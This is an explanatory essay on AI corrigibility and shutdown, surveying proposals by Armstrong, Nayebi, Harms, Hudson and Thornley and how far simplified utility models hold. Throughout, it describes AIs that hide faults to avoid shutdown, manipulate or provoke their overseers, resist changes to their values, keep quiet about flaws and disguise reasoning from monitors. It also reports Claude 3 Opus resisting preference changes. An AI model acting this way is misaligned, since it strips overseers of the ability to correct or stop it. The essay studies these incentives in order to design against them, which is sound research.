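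Under a strict priority order, the AI compares plans by control first and looks at results only to break ties. It chooses the cautious plan over the ambitious one, as the designer wanted. But exact ties are rare. A plan that scored 0.9991 for control would beat one that scored 0.9990, however many paperclips the second produced, so the AI might spend all its time guarding people against less and less likely coups. One remedy is to give the top control score to every plan that leaves people with as much control as they would have had if the AI had done nothing, so that many plans tie and the AI can choose among them by their results.

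All three rules depend on the AI scoring human control correctly. The commenter who wanted mathematics suspected that a function combining success at a task with human control would have undesirable maxima, and that an AI optimising hard enough to be useful would find them. Ordinary scoring errors are enough to cause this. If an AI scores a million plans and sometimes overrates how much control they leave people, the plan it chooses is likely to be one it overrated. Byrnes objects to treating optimisation as a force that acts on the AI from outside. An AI that wants people to stay in control won't look for ways around its own wish, just as Sally would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe the forest was safe. This rules out deliberate cheating, but it doesn't help with an AI whose concept of control has a gap, because that AI would sincerely believe that people were still in charge.

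### Five values in order

In the 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi works out a full priority order for the five values of an assistant playing the off-switch game. The illustrative weights in the last column meet his conditions if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest side effect has a penalty of 0.1.

| Value | Points in each round | Weight |
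|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 34 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch works as well as if the assistant had done nothing, otherwise down to −1 | 23 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if all its messages are true, otherwise −1 | 22 |
| Caution | 0 if a list of other features of the world stays as it would have been, otherwise down to −1 | 21 |
| The task | −1 to 1 | 1 |

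The assistant adds up the weighted points, and the weights are far enough apart that the sum acts like a priority order. Acting without approval turns +34 into −34, a loss of 68. The most the assistant could gain from truthfulness, caution and the task together is 44 + 21 + 2 = 67, so it waits for approval. Even the smallest side effect loses it 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 points, more than the 2 points the task could ever add. Because the score is an ordinary weighted sum, it also satisfies the continuity axiom, which a true priority order violates.

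The method works because the task has a maximum value and side effects have a minimum size. If a side effect could be as small as 0.01, the weight on caution would have to exceed 200 to stop the assistant from accepting it for a better result, and the weights above that one would have to rise too. Nayebi suggests rounding small side effects up or ignoring those below a set size. But if the assistant ignores them, many small effects could add up to a large one.

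Nayebi proves that in a single round, an assistant with suitable weights always waits when it can, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and causes as little disruption as possible, and only then pursues the task. This holds however much the assistant knows and however unreliable the person is. Because this assistant gets points for waiting itself, it would still wait if it were certain that the islanders were wrong, whereas the AI on the island waited only as long as it had something to learn.

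This leaves its users worse off, since the assistant that deletes files served its user better when it sometimes acted without asking. To prove that the assistant does no harm on average, Nayebi also has to assume that switching it off does no harm on average, and that the person refuses every proposal that is worse, given what she knows, than switching it off. The second assumption may fail in practice, because someone who has to approve two hundred proposals a day will probably stop reading them.

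The results for many rounds are much weaker. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest reward possible in one round, where γ is again the discount factor. One of those margins is always smaller than the weight on caution, and the largest reward is more than four times that weight, because the three weights ranked above it are each larger. So 2γ/(1 − γ) must be less than ¼, which means γ must be less than 1/9. A reward two rounds away then counts for less than 1/81 of an immediate one. The theorem therefore applies only to an assistant that hardly looks ahead, but people worry about shutdown mainly with AIs that make long plans.

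A nearly perfect score is also poor evidence of good behaviour in later rounds, because the future counts for so little that an assistant can behave badly in a late round and barely lower its total score. With γ at 1/20, the theorem's limit on the chance of a violation is over 168,000 times looser for five rounds than for one. The guarantee of a net benefit over many rounds is even weaker. It requires the worst expected result of the task, across all histories without a violation, to be at least as good as the best result the task could ever have. Even when the two are equal, the formula allows no error.

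An earlier version of the paper called the design implementable and proposed ways to measure each value in current language models, such as using the probability that the model stops writing as a sign of deference. The 2026 version says the design isn't a ready-made solution for such models, which seems more accurate. The single-round proof still shows that an AI can have a consistent utility function and defer for reasons other than learning, which some readers of the argument about fully updated deference had doubted.

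Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would avoid the weighting. In an October 2025 interview summarised by Wilbin, he proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal, because any competing goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Such an AI would make paperclips only because somebody asked for them. Harms notes that essentially nobody has yet tested the idea by training a model.

### Would the AI stay that way?

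A capable AI might be able to rewrite its own code or build a successor that cares only about paperclips. Byrnes replies that it would do this only as part of a plan, and that such a plan would score very badly for keeping people in control. He admits that this reply doesn't cover changes the AI makes by accident. The reply also depends on how the AI combines its scores. If it accepts a 2 per cent lower score for control in exchange for better results, it may accept a new version of itself that is slightly faster and slightly less careful, and that version may make the same choice again.

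Nayebi's assistant passes its values on to any assistant it creates. Its list of things to leave undisturbed can also include its own values, so that it loses points if it changes them or gets people to change them. This protects the design against tampering, but it may also protect mistakes. Suppose the assistant notices a flaw in its values. A corrigible AI ought to report the flaw, but if this assistant does so and people correct it, its values have changed because of what it did, and its score for caution drops. If it keeps quiet, it has told no lies and loses nothing.

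Rivals are another threat, because an AI that cares only about paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. Byrnes accepts this but doesn't regard it as a defect of the design, because an AI that wants people to flourish is also at a disadvantage against one that is free to remove the oxygen from the air so that its machines don't rust. He thinks an AI that cares about both paperclips and human control could still invent things and carry out long plans, as people do, although people care about much besides results. If he is right, a company that built such an AI would lose some performance, but not most of it. The company would still need some assurance that its competitors were doing the same.

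### Understanding control and wanting it

By 2025 Byrnes was less hopeful. He wrote in the comments that he had become somewhat more sceptical of getting an AI to value a learned concept such as "the humans remain in control". That June he argued in *Foom & Doom 2* that, without a conceptual breakthrough, the kind of AI he expects will pursue its goals with callous indifference to whether people live or die. He still thought the problem less hopeless than Yudkowsky does, and named preferences about the future as one of their disagreements.

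His reason is that understanding what people want doesn't by itself make an AI want it for them. Someone who watches a man queue for ice cream can learn what he wants and how the queue works without caring whether he gets any. Similarly, an AI could learn from books what it means for people to remain in control and use that knowledge only to evade their control. Byrnes thinks today's language models often seem nice because they learned mostly by imitating human text, and so picked up human habits along with human skills. He expects future AIs to learn mainly by reinforcement, as brains do, from a reward function that somebody has to write in code, and nobody knows how to write one that makes an AI care about people for their own sake.

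This leaves his 2021 argument mostly intact. An AI could still have preferences about how things come about, and those preferences could make it accept shutdown. But he came to doubt that designers know how to give it such preferences.

### What Yudkowsky assumes

Byrnes presents his proposal as an alternative to the view that powerful AIs will care purely about future states. He attributes this view to Yudkowsky, but readers disagree about whether Yudkowsky holds it. Byrnes says the argument about fully updated deference illustrates the view. He also cites the essay with the pizza customer, and says almost everything in it would be trivially false if Yudkowsky weren't assuming that preferences concern only future states.

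The commenter who asked for mathematics answered that MIRI's researchers assign utilities to whole worlds, meaning the entire course of a universe, and that Yudkowsky would see nothing wrong with an AI that wanted diamonds in one age and paperclips in the next. Byrnes replied that this is still a preference purely about the future. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* similarly complained that Byrnes had oversimplified Yudkowsky's words and that Yudkowsky might well accept mixed preferences. The pizza essay offers some support for this, since Yudkowsky says there that a person may consistently value the comfortable feeling of certainty while making a decision, though he thinks it unwise when lives are at stake. Byrnes was not persuaded, but he amended the post to allow that he might have misread Yudkowsky.

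Both sides agree that a utility function over whole histories is possible, and that it can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies the function. They differ over which functions a powerful AI is likely to have. Byrnes's critics suspect that any function with the properties he wants would be complicated, so training would be unlikely to produce it. They also take seriously an argument, which *Foom & Doom 2* presents in order to answer, that an AI with mixed preferences will end up with pure preferences about the future as it reflects on what it wants. A wish to tell the truth now gives an AI no reason to make sure it is still truthful next year, while a wish for paperclips next year gives it a reason to remove whatever might get in the way, including its other wishes. This argument has some force against preferences that concern only the present, but less against a wish that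 people remain in control, since that wish covers next year too.

Yudkowsky's argument about deference doesn't depend on the AI caring only about future states. The AI on the island could treat overriding people as somewhat bad in itself, and so care about the path to some extent, and still resist shutdown.

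## Control as a matter of what would have happened

People can lack control over an AI even if it never overrides anyone. Suppose a warehouse robot has a stop button that nobody has any reason to press for a year. In one case, pressing it would have stopped the robot, and in the other, the robot would have carried on working. Its owner would say she was in control only in the first case, although the same boxes went to the same shelves on the same days in both. A utility function over the year's events has to give both cases the same number.

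Whether the owner was in control depends on what would have happened if she had tried to stop the robot. Her preference for a robot that would have stopped is therefore a counterfactual preference, like Bob's family's wish for a doctor who would have given him the kidney if the coin had landed tails.

A defender of history utility could include each robot's code in the description of the state, as we could with the doctor's private intentions. But to score the histories, we would have to work out from the code what each robot would do if somebody pressed the button, so the score would still depend on the counterfactual. Even a button that works perfectly may give the robot's owner very little control if the robot fakes its fault reports so that she never wants to stop it.

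### Freedom under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom has the same structure. His *Republicanism* (1997) discusses slaves whose master is so kind that he never interferes with them. Such a slave may live just as a free man would, but Pettit says he isn't free, because he can do so only as long as his master allows it. Pettit calls freedom *non-domination*, which means that nobody has even an unused power to interfere with you at will.

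A critic could reply that the slave is only worried about risk, since his master might change his mind, or die and leave him to a cruel son. A history utility can represent this worry by giving the bad histories low numbers. As with Ruth and the machine, we can test the reply by removing the risk. Suppose everyone knows that the master will never interfere. Someone who would still rather be free has a counterfactual preference. Many people would probably still prefer freedom, though it is hard to imagine being that sure of anyone's character.

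Pettit, following Isaiah Berlin, also argues that people do not become free by losing the desire to do what they are prevented from doing. A prisoner who loses all desire to leave his cell can do everything he wants, but the door is still locked. He is free to leave only if he could leave whether or not he wanted to. An AI that stops people from wanting to switch it off makes them like this prisoner.

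### Ten points for running and four for stopping

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the shutdown-button model, in which an AI acts, sees whether its programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would make the AI meet five requirements:

1. It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
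3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. It builds other AIs only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Suppose the AI gets 10 points if the programmers don't press the button and it keeps running, 4 if they press it and it stops, and 0 otherwise. Once they have pressed the button, the AI will stop, because 4 is more than 0. But it can influence the programmers before they decide. If it behaves honestly, they will press the button half the time, so it expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 points. If it keeps them from wanting to press the button, for instance by hiding a fault, it expects 10, so it will do that instead.

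The utility function rewards the AI when its behaviour matches the state of the button, and the AI can produce that match by controlling the people who might press the button. The AI therefore gets maximum utility whether the programmers leave the button alone because the AI is working well or because it has deceived them.

A larger reward for stopping can cause the opposite problem. If stopping earns 14 points, then honest behaviour is worth 12 points and getting someone to press the button is worth 14. Soares and colleagues warn that such an AI might do harm on purpose to make its programmers switch it off. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) nevertheless defend giving an AI the goal of being shut down. They argue that if such an AI learned how to escape human control, it would shut itself down instead of harming anyone. They also consider the risk of manipulation less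 serious than Soares and colleagues do.

If the AI gets exactly 10 points for stopping, it has no reason to influence the programmers in either direction. If it loses a point by manipulating them, the reward doesn't have to be exact. Let *c* be the reward for stopping. Honest behaviour is worth 5 + *c*/2, hiding the fault is worth 9, and provoking a shutdown is worth *c* − 1. The AI then prefers honesty as long as *c* is between 8 and 12. The smaller the loss from manipulation, the narrower this range, so an AI that manipulates people easily leaves the least room for error. The right reward can also change. If the AI won a lottery and could now earn 30 points by running, 10 points for stopping would be far too few.

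### Compensating the AI for stopping

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a correction that adjusts to such changes. He imagined someone sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An intelligent AI would try to seize the detonator before betraying anyone, unless it was indifferent to the explosion. To make it indifferent, Armstrong compares possible worlds that share the same history up to a chosen event, such as someone pressing a button. For each world in which the event happens, he sets

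new utility = old utility − average utility with the event + average utility without it.

In the button example, the AI averages 4 points if somebody presses the button and 10 if nobody does, so the correction adds 6 points to every history in which somebody presses it. Stopping is now worth 10 points and ignoring the button is worth 6. Honest behaviour is worth 10 overall, and hiding a fault is worth at most 10, so the AI has no reason to make even a small effort to hide it. If running becomes worth 30 points, the correction rises too.

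The AI still has a utility function over histories, but the utility of a history in which somebody presses the button now depends on the utility the AI could have expected if nobody had pressed it. The counterfactual the designers have included therefore concerns the AI's own score, not the people's control.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds a requirement that an AI should want to keep the switch working even if it can rewrite itself. Armstrong's correction doesn't ensure this. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI writing software for heavy construction machines. Making the machines halt when someone presses the button would take a little extra work. If the AI would lose 100 points because the machines kept going after a shutdown, the compensation would rise by 100 points to match, so the AI would skip the extra work. They note that Armstrong had another version of the method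 that avoids this failure, but it makes the AI act as if it had false beliefs.

The AI also has a strange reason to press its own button. Before it knows whether the button will be pressed, it values each action by the points it would expect if the button stayed unpressed. Suppose it will earn 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. But if it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the AI expects 10 points. The arm doesn't change how the coin lands, but the AI treats it as if it did. An AI that couldn't reach its button might instead plan to do something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button.

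### A robot that people can send anywhere

In 2021 the AI researcher Alex Turner asked whether an agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms could let people redirect it towards any goal they chose. His argument applies to a robot that must end the day in the kitchen, the library or the garden. People can send it to any of the three by remote control, but it can disable the remote control first and go to whichever it prefers.

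Suppose the robot's utility depends only on whether it ends the day in the kitchen, the library or the garden. If people are about to send it to the kitchen, it will let them only if it values neither of the other places more. The same applies on days when they want to send it to the library or the garden. The robot therefore accepts every possible order only if it values all three places equally, in which case it has no goal of its own. Even then, it has no reason to prefer obedience, because it would get the same utility by disabling the remote control and driving to the kitchen by itself.

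We could also let the outcome depend on whether the robot has disabled the remote control, and rank every place with a working remote control above every place without one. The robot would then not disable the remote control. But if it also preferred being sent somewhere to being left alone, it would pester people to send it. In *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?*, a discussion of Turner's argument, one commenter suggested using Armstrong's correction to make being sent and being left alone equally good. Turner replied that manipulating people would still be tied for the best option, and he wanted an agent that strictly preferred not to manipulate them.

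Turner showed that the axioms conflict with this kind of corrigibility if the agent cares only about the final state. Another commenter pointed out that the proof fails if utility can depend on the whole history, including the agent's own actions. As with the pizza customer, whether the agent violates the axioms depends on what we count as an outcome. A designer could subtract points whenever the robot disables the remote control. Turner considers this a hack because it forbids one bad action without representing why it is bad.

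### Utility over policies

A commenter in the same discussion argued that "humans have control over the AI" is a causal claim, which a utility function over states or histories can't express. He considered assigning utilities to policies instead. A policy includes what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so the two warehouse robots have different policies even if nobody presses the button. We could give 20 points to any policy under which the robot would stop if someone pressed the button, and add a point for each box it moves.

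This widens the domain of the utility function but keeps the same axioms, which now apply to lotteries over policies. If outcomes were only histories, the robot's preferences could violate independence, because the value of a quiet year would depend on what the robot would have done if the year had gone differently.

The 20 points would make the robot willing to stop, but not honest. A robot that hides its faults would also get the points if it would stop when somebody pressed the button. It might also move more boxes, because its owner would have less reason to stop it. To represent the owner's control, the function would also have to account for how her decision about the button depends on what she wants and knows.

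The commenter himself called utility over policies "way too general". We can make any policy optimal by giving it a utility of 1 and every other policy 0, just as we could with histories. He suggested describing each policy by a few features and scoring only those, which brings back the problem of choosing the features. It may also be hard to find out which policy a robot has. We can't tell from a year of records what it would have done if somebody had pressed the button. The owner could hold drills, but the robot might recognise them and behave differently.

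### Harms's measure of power

Harms, who wants corrigibility to be an AI's only goal, has tried to measure how much power the person in charge has. His formula defines her power as one average score minus another. For the first, we imagine that she has various possible wishes and acts on them, and we score each result by how well it satisfies those wishes. For the second, we score the results by the same wishes but imagine that she acts on unrelated ones.

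Suppose Lena is equally likely to want soup or salad, and getting the one she wants is worth 1 and the other 0. If an assistant brings whatever she orders, the first average is 1. If her orders were instead based on wishes unrelated to her own, she would get what she wanted half the time, so the second average is ½ and her power is ½. Suppose the assistant then talks her into ordering soup whatever she wants. Both averages are then ½ and her power is 0, even though the assistant still brings what she orders.

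This improves on scoring the robot's response to the button. If a robot deceives its owner so well that she never presses the button, whatever she wants, she has no power over whether it runs. But the formula uses a fixed range of possible wishes, so the assistant loses nothing by changing what Lena actually wants. Harms considered a penalty for moving a person's values away from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He noted that this would discourage the AI from discussing the history of philosophy with someone, since that might change her values. A commenter added that the AI would have a reason not to protect her from other manipulators, because they would have changed her values if it had done nothing. Harms agreed, and says his formula almost certainly doesn't capture what he means by corrigibility.

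Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, suggest training language models with both a formal measure and many examples of corrigible behaviour. In one example, an agent draws cats when told to, because ignoring even one order would take away some of the person's power to correct it. In another, an agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead. They classify this refusal as incorrigible, because the agent is pursuing something other than the person's power. To prevent such harm, they would rely on certifying the people in charge and on technical limits. Their paper is a research plan, so it offers no evidence yet that the training would work.

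### Hudson's narrower definition

Hudson (2024), in *Simplifying Corrigibility*, proposes keeping only the second of the five requirements for the shutdown button, which is that the AI doesn't resist shutdown or changes to its goals. The others could mostly go into the AI's ordinary goal. Building another AI that nobody could stop would be a disaster, but so would starting a nuclear war, and Hudson thinks designers could prevent both by making the AI prefer small, reversible changes.

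One commenter asked how anyone could tell from the state of the universe in a hundred years whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032. Hudson replied that an AI limited to small, reversible actions would avoid manipulating people in the short term, and that researchers could use that time to align it fully. But Hudson admits that nobody yet has the tools to build in such a limit.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a formal method for meeting the remaining requirement. The designers first let the AI refuse shutdown at no loss to itself, so it has no reason to make sacrifices to prevent shutdown by other means. They then score each action by how well the AI could expect to do on its original goal if it refused shutdown, even when it accepts, and add a small bonus for accepting.

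Suppose again that running is worth 10 points and stopping is worth 4, that people would press the button half the time, and that disabling it costs 1 point. With a bonus of 0.1, the AI's options score as follows:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work, and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Work, and accept shutdown | 7 | 10.1 |
| Disable the button, and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
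| Disable the button, and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The AI now does its work and accepts shutdown. It chooses each action only for that action's immediate score, because an AI that tried to raise its later scores would again have a reason to protect its goal. It can still make long plans, since each score is a prediction of everything that would follow.

Hudson's method also removes the AI's reason to build an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails. If the AI refused shutdown, it would expect 5 points with or without the arm, so building it would waste effort. Soares and colleagues had suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this problem.

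Hudson proves that the method makes a goal corrigible if the original goal places no value on its own survival. Hudson also proves that the AI performs as well as before until the first request to shut down or change. In small simulated worlds, ordinary training produced AIs that resisted shutdown, and transforming the goal prevented this. With language models, Hudson changed only the prompt, which greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down.

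Hudson notes that an AI may still block shutdown if it loses nothing by doing so, so designers have to make sure it loses at least a little by disrupting the switch. The method also relies on the AI correctly predicting what would happen if it refused. And it removes only one motive for deception. If the AI could move more boxes by lying to its owner about the load on the shelves, it would lie, unless its original goal gave it a reason to be honest.

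### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley would drop the completeness axiom. His agents have preferences between histories in which they run for the same length of time, but none between histories of different lengths. They choose at random between a short history and a long one.

Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If an AI were indifferent between a short history and a long one, it would prefer the long one as soon as we added a penny to it. Thornley's agents would still have no preference, so designers wouldn't need to balance the rewards exactly.

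Most real choices affect how long an AI is likely to run. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, his agents maximise expected utility but ignore how their actions change those chances. Suppose honest behaviour earns an AI 10 points if it runs for a long time and 4 if it stops early, with equal chances. Hiding a fault loses it 1 point in either case, but raises its chance of a long run to 99 per cent. An ordinary AI expects 7 points from honesty and 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 3 = 8.94 from hiding the fault, so it hides the fault. Thornley's AI treats the chance of a long run as the same either way, so it prefers honesty, which earns 1 point more whatever that chance is.

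Incomplete preferences can expose an agent to a money pump. An AI with no preference between a long history and a short one might swap the long one for the short one, then swap the short one for a long one slightly worse than the first. Thornley says the AI, like the pizza customer, can avoid this by remembering the options it has turned down and never choosing anything worse than one of them. Some philosophers call this irrational, but Thornley replies that designers only need to know whether they can build an agent that does it. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents to behave like this by giving them less reward when they repeatedly choose the same length.

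Hudson objects that this design can reduce performance and doesn't guarantee corrigibility, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Harms worries that an AI that doesn't mind shutdown might still build a successor that does, because that kind is easier to build. Such an AI might also do harm unrelated to the shutdown button, such as burning the world's forests for fuel. Thornley intends his proposal as a third line of defence, in case an AI neither wants what people want nor is reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

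| Proposal | What happens to the utility function | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's utility indifference | Stays a function of histories, with a correction | The AI doesn't protect its switch, and may arrange to press it |
| Utility over policies | Covers policies instead of histories | Can fit any behaviour |
| Harms's measure of power | Depends on how results would vary with people's wishes | Has no good way to count changes in those wishes |
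| Hudson's transformation | Becomes a score for each action, based on what would follow if the AI refused shutdown | The AI may block shutdown if doing so is free |
| Thornley's agents | No single function covers histories of different lengths, because completeness fails | The AI has no built-in reason to make its successors accept shutdown |

### Is corrigibility "anti-natural"?

Yudkowsky calls corrigibility anti-natural, meaning that it is very hard to make a coherent planner willing to be shut off without also giving it a reason to manipulate people into shutting it off. Hudson uses the word more narrowly, for a property that a ranking of end states can't easily express. Corrigibility is clearly anti-natural in Hudson's sense, but so is Ruth's wish to be left alone at night.

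Yudkowsky's claim is harder to judge. Turner's argument supports it for agents that care only about the final state, but the axioms allow agents with other preferences to behave differently. The assistant in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* satisfies all four axioms and still waits for approval, at least in a single round. The difficulty is more practical, because several of these designs depend on a tie or a small bonus, and a capable AI may find a case that the designers didn't balance. The designs also assume that designers can choose an AI's goal exactly, which nobody can do with today's language models.

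Hudson suggests a compromise. An AI that wanted roughly what people want might make itself more cautious and more honest, because people want that too. But it would not make itself willing to accept new goals, because it could expect pursuing them to serve its current goals less well. Designers would therefore have to build in that willingness.

People show that a capable planner can care about what would have happened. A mother may hope that her adult son will take her advice and still want him to be able to refuse it. But she would probably not let him rewrite her values whenever he disagreed with them. As Hudson points out, people mostly resist having their values changed, so they are a poor example of the part of corrigibility that involves accepting such changes.

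## What simplified utility models can still show

Real people are much more complicated than the customer who wants only pizza and money, the owner who knows exactly what a robot's action is worth to her, or the islanders who want a forest, a town or farmland. Much of what researchers believe about deference and corrigibility comes from models like these, in which a few fixed numbers stand for everything somebody wants. Real preferences depend on history, so the models are false about people, and perhaps about future AIs. Researchers can still learn from them, just as physicists and biologists learn a great deal from models they know to be false.

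### When a false assumption does no harm

*Idealisation* is the deliberate use of false assumptions in a theory. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) sorts idealisations by their purpose. A physicist may ignore air resistance because the calculation would otherwise be too hard, and add it back once she has a better computer. She may leave out other details permanently because they make no difference to what she wants to explain. Weather forecasters may use several models that contradict one another because together they predict better than any one of them.

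Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, discuss one of Weisberg's examples, Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. The model behind it ignores collisions between gas molecules, but at low pressure, including them would not change the predictions. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes this as a common criterion, under which a simplification is harmless if replacing it with the truth would make little difference to the model's predictions.

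Other simplifications produce the result. If we ignore the air, a hammer and a feather dropped together land together, but in air the feather lands much later. Ignoring the air is harmless if we drop two cannonballs, so the same assumption can be safe for one question and give the wrong answer to another. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) quotes the philosopher John Earman's rule that an effect isn't genuine "if it disappears when the idealizations are removed".

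Nobody can remove every idealisation from a model. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue that making a model realistic is not just a matter of reversing its simplifications, since scientists seldom start with a complete picture and then simplify it. Luo and Chua reply that it is enough to compare a model with a somewhat less simple one. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity, although its electrons move at an appreciable fraction of the speed of light. Arnold Sommerfeld soon added relativity. His theory agreed with Bohr's for slow electrons and predicted fine details of hydrogen's light that Bohr's missed, even though it still treated the nucleus as having no parts. Nobody has a complete theory of human preference either, but we can add one kind of dependence on history to a simple model and see whether its conclusion changes.

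### Three uses of a model

How much a simplification matters depends on what the model is for. Suppose an engineer simulates a footbridge in still air, and it collapses under its own weight. She can reject the design without simulating wind. A very crude model can be enough to reject a design that fails in an easy case, provided the real case isn't easier in a way that could prevent the failure. For example, the real bridge may stand if the engineer forgot to include its cables in the simulation.

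Arbital treats the shutdown button as an easy case of this kind. The simplified version has a single button that always works, whereas a real AI might also hide a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. If designers can't remove an AI's incentive to interfere with one perfect button, they won't do better with an AI that has more ways to avoid shutdown.

A model can also show that an incentive exists by describing just one situation in which it would operate. Biologists once said that animals hold back in fights because restraint is good for the species. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price showed that selection among individuals could produce restraint too. In a simple version of their model, "hawks" fight until one is injured, and "doves" retreat when attacked. In this example, food is worth 4 points and an injury takes away 10.

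- Two hawks each expect (4 − 10)/2 = −3.
- A hawk that meets a dove gets 4, and the dove gets 0.
- Two doves share the food and get 2 each.

A lone dove among hawks does better than the hawks, and a lone hawk among doves does better than the doves. The population therefore settles at 40 per cent hawks, where both types have an average payoff of 1.2. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, so it doesn't accurately describe any of the species that biologists wanted to explain. Rohwer and Rice argue that it didn't have to, because its purpose was to show how restraint could evolve. They think Weisberg should add a fourth kind of idealisation to his list to cover such models. A similar model of an AI can show that the AI could have a reason to resist shutdown, but not how strong that reason would be or whether other reasons would outweigh it.

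Models used to recommend a design for real use can be simplified the least, because every false assumption has to be harmless in the conditions where people will use the system. A hospital can't work out from a theorem about an owner who never makes mistakes whether its staff will be able to stop a robot at the end of a night shift.

### Four results with history added

To apply Earman's rule to the results about deference, corrigibility and coherence, we have to limit what we add. If we could give an AI any history utility, no result about incentives would hold, because for every possible behaviour there is a history utility that rewards it. In the table, we therefore add only modest kinds of dependence on history: people may mind being overridden, their tastes may change with experience, and people or AIs may care how they get their results.

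| Result | Simplification | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | The owner has one fixed utility for the action and knows it | Stands as an incentive, fails as a recommendation | Minding being overridden strengthens the case for waiting, but changing tastes can make her refusals look like errors |
| Fully updated deference | What people value is a utility function that the AI can learn | Stands unless people mind being overridden a great deal | Changing values make learning slower, but give the AI no reason to leave the switch working |
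| Shutdown-button problem | The AI maximises expected utility | Stands for the designs examined, fails as a proof that no design can work | Caring about history in general doesn't remove the incentive, though some particular preferences about the path do |
| Money pump | Only pizzas and money count | Stands for a customer who wants nothing else and ignores his past choices, fails as a proof that every capable agent needs an end-state utility | Another customer may value the swaps themselves |

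We can add a dislike of being overridden to the off-switch game just by subtracting an amount from the value of acting at once. Changing tastes are harder to add because they alter several assumptions together. Once Nina's love of opera depends on what the app does, we have to ask which of her utilities the app serves, whether she knows it, and what would count as a wrong answer from her. Rice (2019) argues in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* that, contrary to the common view, we can't separate a model's accurate parts from its inaccurate ones and judge them one by one. Nina's case supports him, because we can see that the recommendation fails for her but can't trace the failure to any single assumption.

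In the problem of fully updated deference, assuming a fixed utility function mostly makes the designers' task easier, because an AI can learn one more easily than it can learn values that are still forming. The assistant that earns points for waiting is not a counterexample, because it waits for the points rather than out of uncertainty.

Arbital also lists exceptions, unrelated to history, that limit how often the incentive would lead to conflict. An AI whose values differ slightly from people's may not resist if it has only a limited task, if people would be content with what it plans to do, or if it would lose more than it gained by fighting them.

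### Are the real complications on the designers' side?

MIRI's researchers defend their work on the shutdown button as the study of an easy case. In online material for a 2025 book, reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, they write that "all the extra complications in the real world don't make the problem easier". They now wish they had presented the shutdown button as a problem about learning preferences, in which the AI has to take one yes-or-no answer from people and change its preferences accordingly, without destroying the mechanism or manipulating the answer.

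They are right about many of the complications. Programmers are harder to obey when they change their minds. An AI whose preferences develop with experience also isn't necessarily more willing to accept new ones. MIRI's researchers argue that such an AI will want its preferences to develop in its own way, much as a person who welcomes moral arguments would still refuse a pill that made her want to commit murder.

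*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to think that history alone won't help. It considers an assistant whose reward depends on the instruction it is currently following, and whose utility is the sum of its rewards over the whole history. Suppose it earns 9 points for summarising an article and 4 for completing a tax return. It does what its user asks within each task, but it can earn more over the day by persuading him to forget about his taxes and send it more articles. An instruction to shut down is the extreme case, because the assistant would earn nothing from then on.

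But the restriction to AIs that maximise expected utility may be like the missing cables. Under the 2025 post, one commenter objected that the original *Corrigibility* paper considered only such agents and gave only weak arguments for excluding others. Another thought that a convincing case would need about twenty papers, each weakening the assumptions in a different way and working out how designers could escape the impossibility results. Luo and Chua recommend this gradual method. A third commenter doubted that the axioms were to blame, since he had seen no good argument that a capable AI would accept correction if it were willing to be a money pump.

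Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with the critics of the axioms. In the most extensive money-pump argument, published in 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson first defends completeness and then uses it to defend the other axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself from money pumps by following Thornley's rule about options it has turned down, which Petersen made precise in 2023. They conclude that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. This doesn't show that AI developers will build such agents, or that training will produce them.

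Experiments can't yet show how often the incentive to resist correction matters in practice. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, which MIRI's researchers say they had long predicted. A critic replied that a follow-up study had found about equally capable models that didn't do this. A utility model that shows only that an incentive can exist is compatible with both findings, but the second counts against the stronger claim that resistance comes automatically with intelligence.

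### A truth about what we want

In Arbital's account of fully updated deference, Yudkowsky uses *V* for what people really value. He doesn't claim that people have utility functions, and a note explains that he is "pretending for the sake of simplification" that *V* has been "idealized or rescued into a utility function". To rescue a concept is to keep what was right in it after part of the theory behind it turns out to be false. For example, people still called things hot after they learned that heat isn't a fluid.

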